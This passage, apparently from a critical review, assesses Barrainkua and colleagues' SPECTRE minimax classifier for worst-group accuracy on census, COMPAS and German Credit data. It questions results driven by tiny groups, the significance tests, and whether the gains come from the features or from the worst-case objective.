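Barrainkua and colleagues publish averages and standard deviations, which are sometimes enough to guess the results of individual splits. XGBoost's average for Montana was 15.2% with a standard deviation of 30.4 points, which is exactly what 0% in eight splits and 76% in the other two would give. Its figures for Rhode Island match 0% in two splits and about 74% in the other eight, while SPECTRE averaged 73.3% there. If this guess is right, XGBoost's disadvantage in Rhode Island comes entirely from two splits in which it misclassified everyone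 in some tiny group, perhaps the same person both times.

The ten splits reuse the same people, so they are not ten independent tests of a one-person group. SPECTRE's repeated success on such a person may be a real advantage, since the pattern recurs in several states, but it is very little evidence of how the classifier would treat other members of that group. The comparison would be much more convincing if it left out groups with fewer than 40 examples, as Barrainkua and colleagues' error bounds do.

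The tuning criterion can also affect accuracy for small groups. On the income task in Arizona, where the smallest of 18 race and gender combinations had two people, SPECTRE's worst-group accuracy was 65.7% when tuned for overall accuracy and 43.4% when tuned for the worse-classified label. XGBoost's was 41.2%. Tuning for overall accuracy gave the highest worst-group accuracy of the four criteria in seven of the ten published state results, including one tie.

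Methods that used group labels in training did not always do better on the worst group. In Louisiana, the group method by Sagawa and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 21.0%, half that of logistic regression. A group with one member cannot be in both the training and test data, so raising its weight in training cannot improve its measured accuracy. In Rhode Island, with groups defined by race and gender, the same method had a worst-group accuracy of 65.1%, compared with 63.4% for the version of SPECTRE tuned for overall accuracy. The group method's overall accuracy was also 2.8 points higher.

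### Significance and cost

Barrainkua and colleagues ranked SPECTRE and the seven other methods that do not use group labels by worst-group accuracy on each census task. A Friedman test found that the average ranks differed more than expected by chance. They then compared the methods in pairs with a Nemenyi test, which gave p-values of 0.005 for SPECTRE against logistic regression, 0.012 against XGBoost, and below 0.001 against each of the others.

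Because the test uses ranks, a 47-point gain in one state counts no more than a small gain in another, so a few extreme results cannot produce the finding alone. But a win that depends on one person also counts as much as one that depends on hundreds. The test also treats the tasks as independent, although employment and income data for the same state come from the same survey and partly from the same people. The p-values probably overstate the evidence.

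The same test supports a weaker form of the older finding about tree ensembles. Logistic regression and XGBoost did not differ significantly (p = 1.000), and none of the five other methods designed to help groups without using group labels did significantly better than either.

SPECTRE's overall accuracy in the table is 1.4 to 4.9 points below XGBoost's. Barrainkua and colleagues call a loss of this size reasonable in return for gains of 20 to 40 points in the most vulnerable groups. But in Montana, a loss of 4.9 points means 490 more errors per 10,000 people, and the group with the largest gain may contain only three people in the whole dataset. Accuracy for the gender with the worse result also fell, from 73.4% to 67.7%.

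SPECTRE has higher overall accuracy than logistic regression in all four employment tasks, by 0.2 to 0.6 points. A method that gives up average performance to protect the worst case would normally lower overall accuracy, so part of the improvement on these tasks may come from a more flexible model.

### Two smaller datasets

On COMPAS, which covers 6,167 people in Broward County, Florida, worst-case training did not raise worst-group accuracy by race. Logistic regression scored 59.5%, the highest of any method that did not use group labels. SPECTRE's four versions scored between 53.9% and 59.0%, though their overall accuracy was about one point higher. Two methods that used group labels had the same worst-group accuracy as logistic regression, and another was three points lower.

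Barrainkua and colleagues explain this with the rule from Słowik and Bottou. They trained a minimax risk classifier on each racial group separately, and it did poorly on most of them, which suggests that no classifier of this kind can do well on those groups. This explanation is plausible, but a classifier trained on one group alone also does poorly when the group has too few examples. Worst-group accuracy had standard deviations of up to 19.6 points, which indicates that the worst group is small. Li and colleagues measured much smaller variation for most methods, and their smallest COMPAS group had 9.5% of the data.

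SPECTRE did better on German Credit, where its worst-group accuracy across groups defined by gender and marital status was 62.9%. Logistic regression reached 54.7%, and adversarially reweighted learning, which uses a second model to find regions with high losses and raise their weight, reached 60.9%. SPECTRE's overall accuracy was lower, at 71.1%, compared with 72.7% for logistic regression and 74.0% for adversarially reweighted learning.

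With these groups further divided by age, SPECTRE's worst-group accuracy averaged 44.1%, with a standard deviation of 20.5 points. XGBoost and adversarially reweighted learning both averaged 20.0% with a standard deviation of 24.5 points, which is what accuracies of 50% in four splits and 0% in six would give. An accuracy of exactly 50% suggests that the worst group may have had as few as two people in the test data.

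Some competing methods did so badly on this dataset that beating them means little. The chi-squared method reached 54.9% overall accuracy, and Blind Pareto Fairness reached 47.1%, below the 50% expected from random guessing between two labels. Barrainkua and colleagues reported the Blind Pareto Fairness setting with the best worst-group accuracy, so their choice of settings did not put it at a disadvantage. But the method did well on three of the four datasets that Li and colleagues used, so its results depend heavily on the data or on details of training.

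### Features or worst case?

Unlike logistic regression, SPECTRE uses Fourier features instead of the original columns and minimises the worst-case risk over a moment set instead of the average log-loss. Comparing the two methods cannot separate the effects of these two differences. Comparing SPECTRE with XGBoost or a neural network cannot either, because those models also represent the data differently.

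Barrainkua and colleagues varied the features and the objective separately on their artificial population. They gave logistic regression, the chi-squared method and adversarially reweighted learning the same Fourier features, with the scale tuned the same way. The decision boundaries changed, but worst-group accuracy did not improve much. They attribute the difference to the training objective, because logistic regression ignores worst cases and the other two methods rely on reweighting and steep surrogate losses.

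The paper's best evidence for the worst-case objective comes from a simulated population of 1,000 people with two measurements each. The simulation compares the worst-case classifier with an average-loss classifier on the same Fourier features. The paper reports no such control for the census data, COMPAS or German Credit, so the gains on real data cannot be credited to the worst-case objective.

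The tuning results also leave the question open. Once σ was well chosen, λ0 had only a minor effect on both the artificial population and the real datasets tested. But SPECTRE and average-loss training differ even at λ = 0, so this does not show that they behave alike.

A useful test would train several classifiers on the same Fourier features, with the same splits and tuning. Logistic regression would show what the features contribute. The next classifier would be a minimax risk classifier whose adversary cannot change how often each instance occurs. This amounts to average-loss training with a surrogate loss, so it would show what the change of loss contributes. Any further gain from SPECTRE would come from letting the adversary change those frequencies, which is the part of the method that is supposed to help minorities.

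Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, use a design of this kind for financial data with known groups. They train the same small network with four objectives: the average loss, a robust loss that ignores the groups, the highest group loss, and their own objective, which also allows for changes within each group. Because the network is the same, differences in worst-group accuracy reflect the objective and its tuning rather than how the model represents the data.
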